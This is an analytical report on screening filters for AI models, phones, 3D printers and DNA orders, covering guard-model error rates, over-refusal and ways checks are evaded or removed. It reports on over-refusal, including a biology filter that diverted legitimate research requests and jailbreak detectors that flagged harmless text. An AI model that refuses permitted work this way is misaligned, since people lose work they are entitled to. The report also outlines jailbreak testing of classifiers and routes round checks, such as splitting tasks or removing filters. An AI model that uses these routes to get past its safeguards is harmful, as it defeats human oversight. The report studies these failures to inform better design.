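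The strongest argument for the plan is that a check on the phone can be made before an abuser has a picture. According to Nandy, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, estimates that children themselves took 91% of the images in question, often because someone had groomed or coerced them. The National Crime Agency (2026) argues that once such images exist, criminals can use them for blackmail and repeated exploitation, so preventing them "can stop abuse before it starts".

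The government wants to make it "impossible" for anyone under 18 to take, view or send a nude image. Taken literally, that requires a false-negative rate of zero, which no classifier can achieve. California's June draft on gun-blocking printers would have barred regulators from demanding a rate of zero. The government's announced principles also set no limit on false alarms and make no exception for lawful uses, such as a 17-year-old photographing a rash for a doctor. Because the filter would be on by default on every phone, it would also restrict adults who cannot or do not want to prove their age.

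A cross-party group led by Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, and the Labour MP Jess Phillips wants to go further. Bergmann reports that under its proposal, every phone and tablet would check pictures and videos for child sexual abuse and obscure suspect ones before they appeared on screen. The check would apply to adults as well as children and cover AI-generated images. It would also have to prevent people from creating or livestreaming such material, and manufacturers would have to add it to existing devices through a compulsory update. Nash has said he will put the proposal forward as an amendment to a planned national security law if the government does not adopt it, though the House of Lords has rejected similar amendments from him.

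On 1 December, Nandy said the government was considering such a requirement for all smartphones (Lynch, 2026, *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*). About 50 Labour MPs reportedly support the idea. As of early December, Parliament has passed neither this proposal nor the promised law on children's phones.

In Big Brother Watch's *BBC – Former minister calls for device-level spyware on Britons' phones* (2026), Jack Coulson, the civil-liberties group's head of advocacy, calls the software "experimental AI spyware". That is a poor description of a filter that only obscures pictures, and Bergmann's account of the proposal mentions no reports to the police. But the warning about wider uses still applies, because once every phone had a classifier that its owner could not switch off, a later update could make it report matches as well as hide them.

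The proposal does not specify how accurate the detection must be or what should happen after a false alarm. Bergmann illustrates the risk with the German police figure for irrelevant reports, which is not a software error rate. If an owner looks at 100 harmless pictures a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, the phone would obscure a harmless picture about once every 100 days, which most people could probably tolerate. Across 50 million phones, this would happen half a million times a day. If each false alarm also produced a report, the police would receive more mistaken reports in a day than Germany received from NCMEC in total in 2024.

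## Filters on AI models run on the user's own hardware

A phone filter checks pictures from any source, but the software that generates an AI picture can also check it before anyone sees it. Many people make pictures and text with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. A company that offers a model online can put a filter between the model and the customer, but when a model runs on a private computer, the computer's owner controls both the model and the filter.

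### What happens when a model runs locally

Suppose an illustrator needs a picture of a battlefield surgeon for a history book and has installed an image model at home. They type a description, called a prompt, and the model changes random noise step by step into a picture that fits it. The program then displays or saves the picture. Nothing has to leave the computer. If the program includes an output filter, it checks the finished picture before showing or saving it, and withholds it if the filter flags it.

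A program can also check before the output is finished. *InGuard* (2026), a study of five open-weight image models, compares a filter that classifies the text of the prompt and then the finished picture with one that works inside the image model. The second filter classifies the numerical form of the prompt, weakens the parts linked to harmful concepts and examines the half-finished picture. For text, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, explains that an output check is useful because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer.

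A hosted service follows the same steps on the company's servers, where the company can also link requests from the same account. If a customer rewords a refused request fifty times, the company can notice and suspend the account, whereas on a private machine only the user sees the refusals.

### Why a list of known items fits badly

Hash matching catches many abuse images because people keep sharing the same ones. An image model produces a different picture each time it starts from different noise, even with the same prompt, so there is usually no earlier copy to match. Newly written text and newly generated 3D designs usually have no earlier copy either. AI-redesigned proteins pose a similar screening problem for DNA companies, although the companies' software can still look for distant resemblances to a natural protein.

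A filter has to judge what the output contains and, often, what someone is likely to do with it. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shieldstral* that content that suits a cybersecurity research tool could be deeply harmful on a mental health support platform. A filter on a home computer usually has access only to the prompt and the output.

Some pictures look ordinary but are harmful because of their purpose. For example, a filter that looks only for nudity and blood would let through an official-looking notice with false medical advice. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tests image safety beyond overtly harmful pictures, across ten kinds of risk that include harmful disinformation and chemical and biological hazards.

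### The safety checker in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was one of the first good image generators that people could run at home, and it came with an output filter. The filter uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar lists. According to *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test of image classifiers, the filter measures how far the generated picture's list lies from the lists for sensitive concepts such as "nude", and blocks the picture if it is too close to any of them. In symbols, it flags a picture x if, for some concept i,

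d(E(x), cᵢ) < tᵢ

where E(x) is the picture's list of numbers, cᵢ is the concept's list, d is the distance between them and tᵢ is the threshold for that concept. The rule has the same form as perceptual hash matching, but each entry stands for an idea instead of one known picture. This allows the filter to flag something new.

The developers published the concepts only as numbers, without naming them. *DiffGuard* (2024) reports that researchers later identified them by reverse engineering. It counts 17 concepts, while *UnsafeBench* counts 20. The secrecy made it harder for an artist to understand why the program had blocked a picture. The filter was meant to stop only sexually explicit images, not violent or deceptive ones.

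Newer classifiers don't agree on what is unsafe either. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training pictures affect an image model, ran four filters over 7.94 million training pictures. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21%, ShieldGemma 1.72%, the old Stable Diffusion checker 2.43% and LlamaGuard-3 12.76%. These percentages don't show which pictures were actually unsafe, so they are not error rates. But LlamaGuard-3 flagged about 900,000 more pictures than LlavaGuard, so a user's choice of filter largely determines what gets blocked.

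### Guard models

The modern equivalent of the safety checker is a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the inputs or outputs of another AI model. Many guard models are small language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Their training datasets have grown more than the models themselves. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, reports that Meta trained the first Llama Guard in 2023 on about 14,000 examples. YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard model, was trained on 2.8 million, and the smaller of its two versions has less than a tenth as many parameters as the first Llama Guard.

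Older guards have fixed categories of harm, while newer ones often let the user write the rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight guards for text, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that reason from a policy the developer supplies before labeling anything (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025)). ROOST, a non-profit that builds shared safety tools, finds that the vast majority of the open-weight safety models released to developers in 2026 accept a policy this way.

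Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes one of these, a guard with 3 billion parameters for both text and images. The user supplies the content and a yes-or-no question, such as whether it promotes physical violence. The model produces one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the program turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

By default, the filter flags content that scores above 0.5. A hospital could write a policy that allows pictures of wounds, and a school could write one that forbids them. On a private machine, the owner therefore decides what is forbidden. This works well for a parent or a small business, but it gives a government no assurance that the machine enforces the law.

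Developers usually report a single figure, the F1 score, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of forbidden items caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Shieldstral's F1 score averaged 84.9% on text and 83.8% on images. The text score equals that of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard, a model nearly seven times as large. An F1 score does not show whether a guard's errors are mostly missed violations or false alarms. One version of Shieldstral, trained only on public data, had a precision of 90.8% on a validation set but caught only 46% of the violations. When the developers added examples written by a language model, recall rose to 95% and precision fell to 75.9%. The final model, which blends several versions, reached 92% precision and 85.7% recall.

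### How often guard models are wrong

Three evaluations from 2026 report both kinds of error for guards that people can download.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used 1,100 unambiguously harmful requests and 300 unambiguously harmless ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared guards on about 1,200 items, half of them harmless, from six existing collections. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) ran 14 guards on 79,331 texts, many of them crude or insulting passages of ordinary writing.

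Harsh and colleagues give precision and recall but not false-positive rates. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the missing figure:

f = R · (b / (1 − b)) · (1/P − 1)

where b, the share of their texts labelled unsafe, is 54.7%. Each cell in the table gives the false-positive rate and then the false-negative rate.

| Guard model | Waibl and colleagues: clear-cut requests | Hu: mixed collections | Harsh and colleagues: mostly ordinary web text |
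|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.3% / 7.5% | 13.1% / 10.9% | 33% / 26% |
| Llama Guard | 2.0% / 29.6% (version 4) | 4.8% / 34.5% (version 3) | 11% / 67% (version 4) |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0% / 81.7% (small version) | 3.8% / 50.2% (large version) | 12% / 55% (small version) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% / 5.1% (8 billion parameters) | Not tested | 46% / 16% (4 billion parameters) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 0.0% / 11.0% | Not tested | 7% / 75% |

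WildGuard wrongly flagged one harmless item in 300 in one test and one in three in another, mainly because the test items differed. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline content, so their results measure how guards perform on items that almost everyone would classify the same way. Even on these items, a guard that raised no false alarms on 300 harmless requests could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%, by the rule of three.

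The harmless texts in the largest test all came from one collection, which a separate program had scored for toxicity. Texts that scored below 0.5 counted as safe, so two texts with nearly the same score could get opposite labels. Many of the errors are therefore disagreements between two programs about rude language. The 46% for Qwen3Guard suggests that the guard would block some angry dialogue in fiction, but it is not an estimate of the share of ordinary requests that the guard would block.

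How the user treats doubtful cases matters as much as which guard they install. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial". When Harsh and colleagues counted this label as unsafe, the guard caught 84% of the unsafe texts, with a false-positive rate of 46%. Counting it as safe cut the false-positive rate to about 7%, but the guard then caught only 47% of the unsafe texts.

Hu suggests choosing a guard by its expected cost per item. In this report's symbols, with m for the false-negative rate and λ for how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, the cost is

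(1 − b)·f + b·λ·m

Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. With Hu's error rates, Llama Guard 3 is a better choice than WildGuard unless a miss is at least 35 times as bad as a false alarm, even though Llama Guard 3 misses about three times as many harmful items. WildGuard may have had an advantage in this test because its training data overlapped with one of the collections. For private use, most people will prefer a guard that rarely interrupts them. Someone worried about help with biological weapons would consider a miss far more than 35 times as bad as a false alarm and choose WildGuard.

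### What a local guard costs to run

Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and TechInformed, a technology publication, reports the same for OpenAI's smaller guard. Many gaming computers have such a card. But the main model also needs memory, so a user with one card may have to use a smaller guard or a smaller main model.

Waibl and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request on an H100, a data-centre processor. A home computer would be slower. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with only 0.6 billion parameters, still caught 92.7% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The computing power needed is therefore not a serious obstacle to filtering clear-cut text locally.

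Guards that write out their reasoning need more computation, because each decision takes many words of output instead of one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends its guards for cases where speed matters less than a high-quality, explainable label. Output checks can also delay answers, since the program may have to hold each one back until the guard has checked it.

### The best hosted classifiers

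Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of filters on a hosted service. Its classifiers are meant to detect assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the early system. The system raised the refusal rate on 5,000 customer conversations by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone, increases that a company with many customers would notice.

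The successor is much cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, begin with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it writes. In its basic form the probe calculates

p = σ(w · a + β)

where a is the list of activations, w holds the weights learned in training, β is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost nothing. In the paper's example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

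The probe monitors every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then combines both models' scores. Because flagging a conversation only triggers a second check, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low without refusing many harmless requests.

Anthropic ran this system silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests and needed 3.5% as much additional computing power as the previous generation. The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the system would have wrongly refused at most about one request in 2,000. Paid testers spent roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to defeat it. They found one method that worked on more than five of the eight target questions, and none that obtained at least half the normal detail on all eight. Experts outside the testing programme had used considerable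 effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

These results are better than those of any downloadable guard in the table, but Anthropic's classifiers have a narrower task. They cover one group of weapons, whereas the guards have to cover everything from insults to fraud.

A program that runs an open-weight model on a private machine has access to the model's activations, so its developer could add a probe that is as cheap to run as one on a hosted service. But the program would lose the savings a hosted service gets from checking many customers' requests together. Waibl and colleagues found that this cut the cost of running Qwen3Guard on their 1,400 prompts from 18 cents to 0.6 cents.

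The larger loss is oversight, because nobody can monitor a person working alone with a downloaded model. Anthropic's testers had to send every attempt to its servers, where the company could study what they did and improve the classifiers. The owner of the machine can also leave out any filter that is separate from the model.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Developers call it over-refusal when a model or filter blocks a legitimate request, such as a nurse's question about which dose of a drug is fatal or a teacher's question about how a terrorist group recruited its members. The best-known test for over-refusal, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. The harmless prompts use words that often appear in dangerous ones, and a typical example is a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process.

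Hu asked six general-purpose open-weight models to act as moderators on part of XSTest. OLMo-2-7B flagged 9% of the harmless prompts, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97%, and the other four flagged between 21% and 36%. Llama's high rate came partly from the question format. The model had to answer A or B, and its false-positive rate fell to 33% when Hu swapped the letters. A model is a poor basis for a filter if a trivial change in wording alters so many of its decisions.

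Dedicated guards had lower false-positive rates across Hu's collections than the general models, which averaged 33%. But when Waibl and colleagues tested harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, every specialised jailbreak detector wrongly flagged more than 25% of them, and Lakera Guard flagged 82%. The detectors apparently respond to the form of an attack whether or not the request is harmful. That would be a particular nuisance for security researchers, who handle attack text as part of their work.

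Specialist subjects are also difficult for guards. *ExpGuard* (2026) tests guards on medical, legal and financial content, and reports how much each catches at a fixed false-positive rate. One version of a guard called Aegis caught about half of the harmful medical requests at a 1% rate and 73% at a 5% rate. A hospital that wanted few false alarms would therefore miss many more harmful requests.

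A clearer policy can help a guard distinguish discussion of a sensitive subject from a request for help with causing harm. Artificial Analysis gave some guards a definition of "benign mention", which covers sensitive subjects raised for education, news, fiction or prevention. Under this definition, it is safe to ask about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history, but not to ask for help planning one. However, a DNA company can check who its customers are, while a local guard cannot check whether a question comes from a student or an attacker.

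Harmless pictures can also resemble harmful ones. Anatomical drawings, breastfeeding advice and paintings of nudes share visible features with pornography, and the illustrator's picture of a battlefield surgeon may resemble a scene of torture. *OVERT* (2025) provides 4,600 harmless prompts that tend to make image generators refuse and 1,785 unsafe ones, in nine categories. The unsafe prompts are included so that a generator can't earn a perfect score by accepting everything.

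### Safeguards inside the model

A developer can also try to make the model itself less capable of producing harmful output, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data. This safeguard does not depend on the user keeping a separate program running.

The strongest evidence comes from text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, some on data that had passed through a multi-stage filter to remove material relevant to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge.

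The experimenters then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. Models with safeguards added after the main training withstood less than a tenth as much. This is encouraging for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, so a model that can search the internet might find and use what its developer removed. *Deep Ignorance* found that techniques that disrupt the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects gave additional protection against dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering also removes material that legitimate researchers may want, and they cannot recover it by explaining their purpose. The experiment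 does not show how filtering would work on much larger models, which may be better at inferring the missing facts from the science that remains.

Developers of image models have used the same approach for years. According to *ConceptPrune* (2024), the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit pictures out of its training data. *No Safe Dose* measured how well this works by training similar models on data with different shares of flagged pictures.

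| Flagged pictures in the training data | Outputs judged unsafe after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15–17% |
| 0.6% | 19% |
| 1.21% | 20% |
| 9.6% | 26% |

Removing every flagged picture from the training data reduced unsafe outputs, but most remained. The filter may have missed some unsafe pictures, since at least one of the other three classifiers flagged 14.7% of those it had passed. But when a model was trained on a smaller set that all four classifiers had passed, about 14% of its outputs were still unsafe. The model may be combining harmless elements into something harmful. The program that judged the outputs may also be flagging harmless pictures. It flagged about a third of the outputs from early in training, when they were presumably crude, even for the model trained without flagged pictures.

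Filtering seems to work better for biology than for pictures. This may be because making a biological weapon requires specific facts that ordinary text rarely contains, whereas a model can learn the parts of a violent scene from thousands of innocent photographs.

Developers can also suppress a subject after training. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) retrained an early version of Stable Diffusion to avoid nudity and tested it on 4,703 prompts designed to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found 15 exposed body parts, down from 646 before the retraining. The detector can make mistakes, so 15 is not an exact count. The paper warns that such strict suppression may affect related subjects, which could include medical and artistic pictures.

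### Laws on abusive image generators

Recent laws mostly deal with the people who make, supply or misuse image generators. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. The word "adapted" covers a person who retrains a general open-weight image model for this purpose. A general model is not illegal under this wording merely because somebody could misuse it.

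Testing whether a model can produce abuse images could itself be a crime, so in November 2025 the British government proposed allowing authorised organisations to do it. Such testing would help developers check whether their safeguards work before they release a model they cannot recall. In December 2025 the government announced a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

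The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, applies later, when images are published, and does not ban the generators. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Neither the British offence nor the American law requires a filter on the user's device. The cross-party British proposal for phones and tablets comes closest, but it would not cover the desktop computers people use to run larger image models.

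## False alarms and harmless lookalikes across the cases

Published false-positive rates for these checks range from about three in 100 million to about one in three. Much of the difference comes from what each check looks for and which harmless items the testers used, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean better software.

### The measured error rates

In the table, "ordinary" means the testers did not pick the harmless items for their resemblance to forbidden ones, and "confusing" means the harmless items do resemble forbidden ones. Where the table has "no figure found", the makers may still have unpublished measurements.

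| Check | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Harmless items in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote detection in image software | No figure found | No figure found | Murdoch tried to cause false alarms and could not |
| Early gun-image classifiers, Li and colleagues | No separate figure | No separate figure | Both kinds, from a cup to toy guns |
| One gun part, Columbia University's shape signature | 0 of 1,000 | 0.05% | Ordinary: scanned objects and mechanical parts |
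| Many kinds of weapon, best detector tested by Liu and colleagues | 32.7% | No separate figure | Confusing: 200 lookalikes such as toy guns |
| DNA orders, six tools | 0–3.3% | 0.2–4.8% | Mostly ordinary: 500 fragments from ten harmless organisms |
| Benchtop synthesisers | No figure found | No figure found | No test found |
| PhotoDNA, tested in Leuven | 0.001–0.03% | 17.8–24.1% | Portraits, which resemble each other |
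| NeuralHash, tested in Leuven | 0.01% | 64.7%, counting only exact matches | The same portraits |
| NeuralHash, tested by Apple | 0.000003% | No figure found | Ordinary: 100 million photographs |
| NeuralHash, tested by Apple | 0 of about 500,000 | No figure found | Confusing: adult pornography |
| Nudity filters on phones | No figure found | No figure found | No test found |
| WildGuard, a downloadable AI filter | 0.3% | 7.5% | Ordinary: clear-cut requests |
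| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | Both kinds, from six collections |
| Anthropic's hosted AI filter | 0.05% | No figure found | Ordinary: customers' requests |

The Leuven rates come from a collection of about 198,000 celebrity portraits. A picture counts as a false alarm if it matched any different-looking picture in the collection. This resembles checking an upload against a list of that length, but only if the list is also made up of celebrity portraits. The table omits the much lower rates often claimed for PhotoDNA because nobody has published the tests behind them.

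Companies that scan uploads usually publish the share of their flags that were wrong rather than the number of false alarms per item scanned, but Microsoft's figures for 2024 allow a rough conversion. If 0.54% of its flags were wrong, as the European Commission reports for Google, its 26,000 or so correct flags came with about 140 false alarms, or 1.5 per 100 million items. That is half the rate Apple measured for NeuralHash. The companies may use different settings, but the estimate suggests that matching against a list produces very few false alarms on ordinary pictures.

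### A million print jobs

Suppose 10,000 people each print 100 objects a year. Ten of these million jobs are for forbidden gun parts, and the detector catches all ten.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the detector stops about 100 harmless jobs along with the 10 dangerous ones, so one flag in 11 is correct. At 0.3%, it stops about 3,000 harmless jobs, and only one flag in 301 is correct. Columbia University's test produced no false alarms on 1,000 harmless models, which is compatible with either rate.

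An individual owner would hardly notice the difference. Someone who prints 100 objects a year would expect one false alarm per century at the lower rate and about one every three years at the higher rate. But at least 9,990 of the 10,000 owners never print a forbidden part, so every flag they get is a false alarm.

### Heavier use of an AI model

A person with an AI model at home can produce more outputs in a day than the number of objects most people print in a year. If the filter wrongly flags a share f of n outputs, the user should expect n · f false alarms. The table applies the same two rates to a machine that runs every day and never produces anything forbidden.

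| Outputs per day | False alarms per year at 1 in 10,000 | False alarms per year at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Less than 1 | 22 |
| 200 | 7 | 219 |
| 2,000 | 73 | 2,190 |

An illustrator who generates 200 pictures a day might accept seven false refusals a year but probably not four a week. Even at the 0.05% false refusal rate that Anthropic measured on its hosted service, the illustrator would get one about every ten days.

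False alarms do more damage when the outputs depend on each other. An AI agent carries out a long task through many steps, and one refusal can stop the whole task. If the filter checks n steps and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless task finishes without interruption is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If false alarms are independent, a 500-step task has a 95% chance of finishing without one when the rate is 1 in 10,000 per step, but only a 22% chance when the rate is 0.3%. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests tripped the safeguards on Anthropic's most capable public model that summer, and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

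### People whose work is close to the forbidden class

An average rate can hide a group of people for whom the check fails constantly. Let w be the share of harmless items that come from people whose work resembles the forbidden class, f₁ the false-positive rate on those items and f₂ the rate on everyone else's. The overall rate is

f = w · f₁ + (1 − w) · f₂

Suppose 10,000 of the million print jobs come from prop makers, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their props. The 10% is invented, but it is lower than the 32.7% that Liu and colleagues measured on lookalikes.

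| Group | Harmless jobs | False-positive rate | Wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop makers | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | About 990,000 | 0.01% | 99 |
| Both together | About 1,000,000 | 0.11% | 1,099 |

Prop makers send 1% of the jobs but get 91% of the false alarms. Screening wrongly blocks ten props a year for a maker who prints 100. A test on ordinary objects would show a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a thousand times lower than the rate for props. Even a random sample of 1,000 harmless jobs would contain only about ten props, and would have a one-in-three chance of producing no false alarms.

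In the DNA comparison by Laird and colleagues, about 6% of the six tools' decisions on fragments of the laboratory bacterium *E. coli* K-12 were false alarms, compared with 0.6% for the other nine organisms. A laboratory that works mainly with K-12 would therefore have about five times the average false-alarm rate of 1.1%.

Faces cause a similar problem for image matching. In the Leuven test, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash gave 24 of the 198,000 portraits the same fingerprint as a different-looking portrait. They found no such matches among about 200,000 pictures without people. Apple later reproduced their results.

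A NeuralHash fingerprint has 96 binary digits. If pᵢ is the share of pictures in which digit i is a 1, and the digits are independent, two random pictures get the same fingerprint with probability

P = Π (pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²)

where the product runs over all 96 digits. A digit that is a 1 in half the pictures contributes a factor of 0.5, the smallest possible. One that is a 1 in 80% of them contributes 0.68, so it separates pictures less well. In pictures without people, every digit was a 1 between 35% and 65% of the time, but for portraits 30 of the 96 digits fell outside that range. The digits were also correlated. As a result, the fingerprint distinguished portraits only about as well as 31 random digits would.

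Who risks a false alarm depends on the features the check uses. Parents who photograph an undressed child and doctors who photograph patients are more likely to be flagged by a classifier than by a list of known images. A classifier flagged the father whom Google reported. People with no interest in guns or props also risk false alarms from gun detectors. 3D Printing Industry reports that the electronics company Adafruit expects them on pipes, brackets, wheelchair parts and prosthetics.

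Biologists have had the worst experience with AI filters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model, so that people in other fields could use Fable 5 sooner. In August the company reduced these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results gained most. The filter still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a virologist could find the model nearly useless for work despite the overall drop. Anthropic said that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

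### Remedies for wrongful blocks

The main remedies differ in how much of the user's work somebody else has to see.

| Remedy | What somebody else sees |
|---|---|
| Human review | Every flagged item |
| Appeal | The disputed item and the user's explanation |
| Customer vetting | Who the user is and what they do, but not each item |
| Exemption for a type of machine or user | Proof that the exemption applies |
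| Several matches before acting | Nothing until the user reaches the threshold |
| Agreement between two different checks | Nothing, if both run on the user's machine |

Human review suits checks that raise few flags. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, the 1,109 flags in the prop-maker example would take about 92 hours a year, mostly spent clearing props. Reviewers also make mistakes when they see only the item, as Google's reviewer did with the father's medical photographs.

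Appeals can correct some of those mistakes. In the EU in 2024, 216 Google users appealed against suspensions and Google reinstated 19 accounts. Its reviewers rejected only ten flags from hash matching that year, so some of the appeals probably caught errors the reviewers had missed, though Google may have restored other accounts for unrelated reasons. The number of appeals is a poor measure of how many people a company has wrongly blocked. For example, complaints to the French social app Yubo fell from 1,159 to 31 in a year, while the cases it identified fell by only 42%. Appeals also take too long to help someone who needs a print or a picture the same day.

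Vetting is more promising for people whose work is close to the forbidden class. If the prop makers in the example could qualify for an unrestricted printer, wrongful blocks would fall from 1,099 to 99. Anthropic has such programmes for biologists and people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a more permissive version of the model for vetted users, at first only at American organisations. But amateurs, students and small foreign laboratories may be unable to qualify, however harmless their work is.

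Exemptions take less effort but are often too narrow. California's law exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, which would not help a hobbyist who prints costumes and cabinet brackets on the same machine. Thingiverse exempts props and toys regardless of who makes them, so a person or program has to decide whether a file is a prop or a gun.

Apple's threshold of 30 matches is the best-known example of requiring several matches before flagging someone. This works well for people whose false alarms are rare accidents. In the printing example, an ordinary owner has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of two or more false alarms in 100 jobs. But a prop maker, who can expect ten false alarms in 100 jobs, would still have a 98% chance of reaching a threshold of five. A threshold also lets the first few forbidden items through. This may be acceptable when the aim is to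 find people with large collections of abuse images, but not when one printed part is enough to make a weapon.

Requiring two different checks to agree avoids that problem because both examine the same item. In the NIST data, 33 harmless fragments set off at least one of the six tools, but only one set off two. A rule that any two tools must agree would have removed the other 32 false alarms without missing any sequence of concern. The remaining fragment came from *E. coli* K-12, so combining tools may help least with the closest lookalikes.

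Two checks can also run one after the other, as in Anthropic's hosted filter, so that the second clears many of the first one's false alarms.

### When nobody else may see the work

If no third party may look at what someone is making, human review and ordinary appeals are impossible. Vetting can still work because it examines the person. A manufacturer could give a vetted prop maker an unrestricted printer without learning what they print, but it would have to trust them from then on.

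For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked biology, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. A developer could improve an offline filter in the same way before distributing it. After that, the developer would learn which harmless items the filter blocks only if users chose to report them.

An institution can review its own staff's flagged requests. Under a scheme Anthropic began introducing in autumn 2026, business customers keep their data on cloud systems they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. A hospital could clear a false alarm without showing a patient's records to the AI company. This works because the hospital is separate from the employee who made the request. At home, users would review their own requests and could override any block, so the block would serve only as a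 warning.

### The cost of a warning, a refusal and a report

A check's tolerable error rate depends on what happens after a flag. Let G be the good that one correct flag does and C the harm that one false alarm does. With s for the share of forbidden items caught and b for the base rate, as before, the check does more good than harm if

f < s · b · G / ((1 − b) · C)

The table applies this to the million print jobs, assuming that one wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm and stopping a forbidden print does 1,000 units of good. A mistaken warning does only a twentieth as much harm as a wrongful refusal, but four in five people who want the forbidden part ignore the warning. A correct report does twice as much good as a correct refusal because the police may also prevent later prints, but a mistaken report does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

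| Response | Good from a correct flag | Harm from a false alarm | Highest tolerable false-positive rate | False alarms at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 200 | 0.05 | 4% | 40,000 |
| Refusal | 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Report to police | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.002% | 20 |

All these values are invented, and many people would object to 10,000 wrongful refusals for the sake of ten gun parts. Someone who values a prevented gun part half as highly should halve every acceptable rate, but the rate for reports would still be 500 times lower than for refusals. Columbia University's target of 0.01% would be easily low enough for a printer that refuses jobs, but five times too high for one that reports its owner.

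Apple's two 2021 systems followed the same logic. Apple set a limit of one in a trillion on the chance of wrongly flagging an account, but published no error rate for the nudity warnings. When a warning would also notify a young child's parents, the picture stayed on the child's device so that the parents could check it.

Anthropic defended its broad biology filter by arguing that a miss could be catastrophic, which makes G very large. Sending a blocked request to a weaker model also reduces C, because the user still gets an answer. The remaining C was large enough to matter commercially. Joseph Perla, a company founder, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

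The formula can also give different results for different groups. The detector in the example wrongly stops 0.11% of all harmless jobs, well below the 1% limit for refusals, but it stops 10% of the prop makers' jobs. If forbidden parts are less than ten times as common among their jobs as among everyone's, the harm to prop makers outweighs the good of screening their jobs, and refusing those jobs would be unjustified even though the check passes on average.

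## Evasion and removal when the owner controls the machine

Error rates apply only to items that go through a working check. People who control their own machine can change the item, take the job elsewhere or remove the check.

### Five kinds of failure

Someone can alter a known forbidden item so that it no longer matches, or make a new one not on any list. They can split a task so that no single part looks forbidden. They can also use a supplier or machine that does not screen, or remove the check from their own machine. The evidence for these failures varies a lot.

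| Failure | Cases with measurements | Cases with only arguments or reports |
|---|---|---|
| A known item altered | Banknote images, one gun part, DNA sequences, copies of photographs, requests to AI models | Other gun parts |
| A new item | Banknotes without the watermark, harmful requests that guard models miss | Newly designed gun parts, new abuse images |
| A divided task | Short pieces of redesigned DNA | Gun files split into segments, AI tasks split into several questions |
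| An unscreened supplier or machine | DNA companies, in a purchasing test that the industry disputes | Printers and synthesisers already sold, encrypted messaging apps |
| Removal of the check | None found | Image software, 3D printers, AI filters on private computers |

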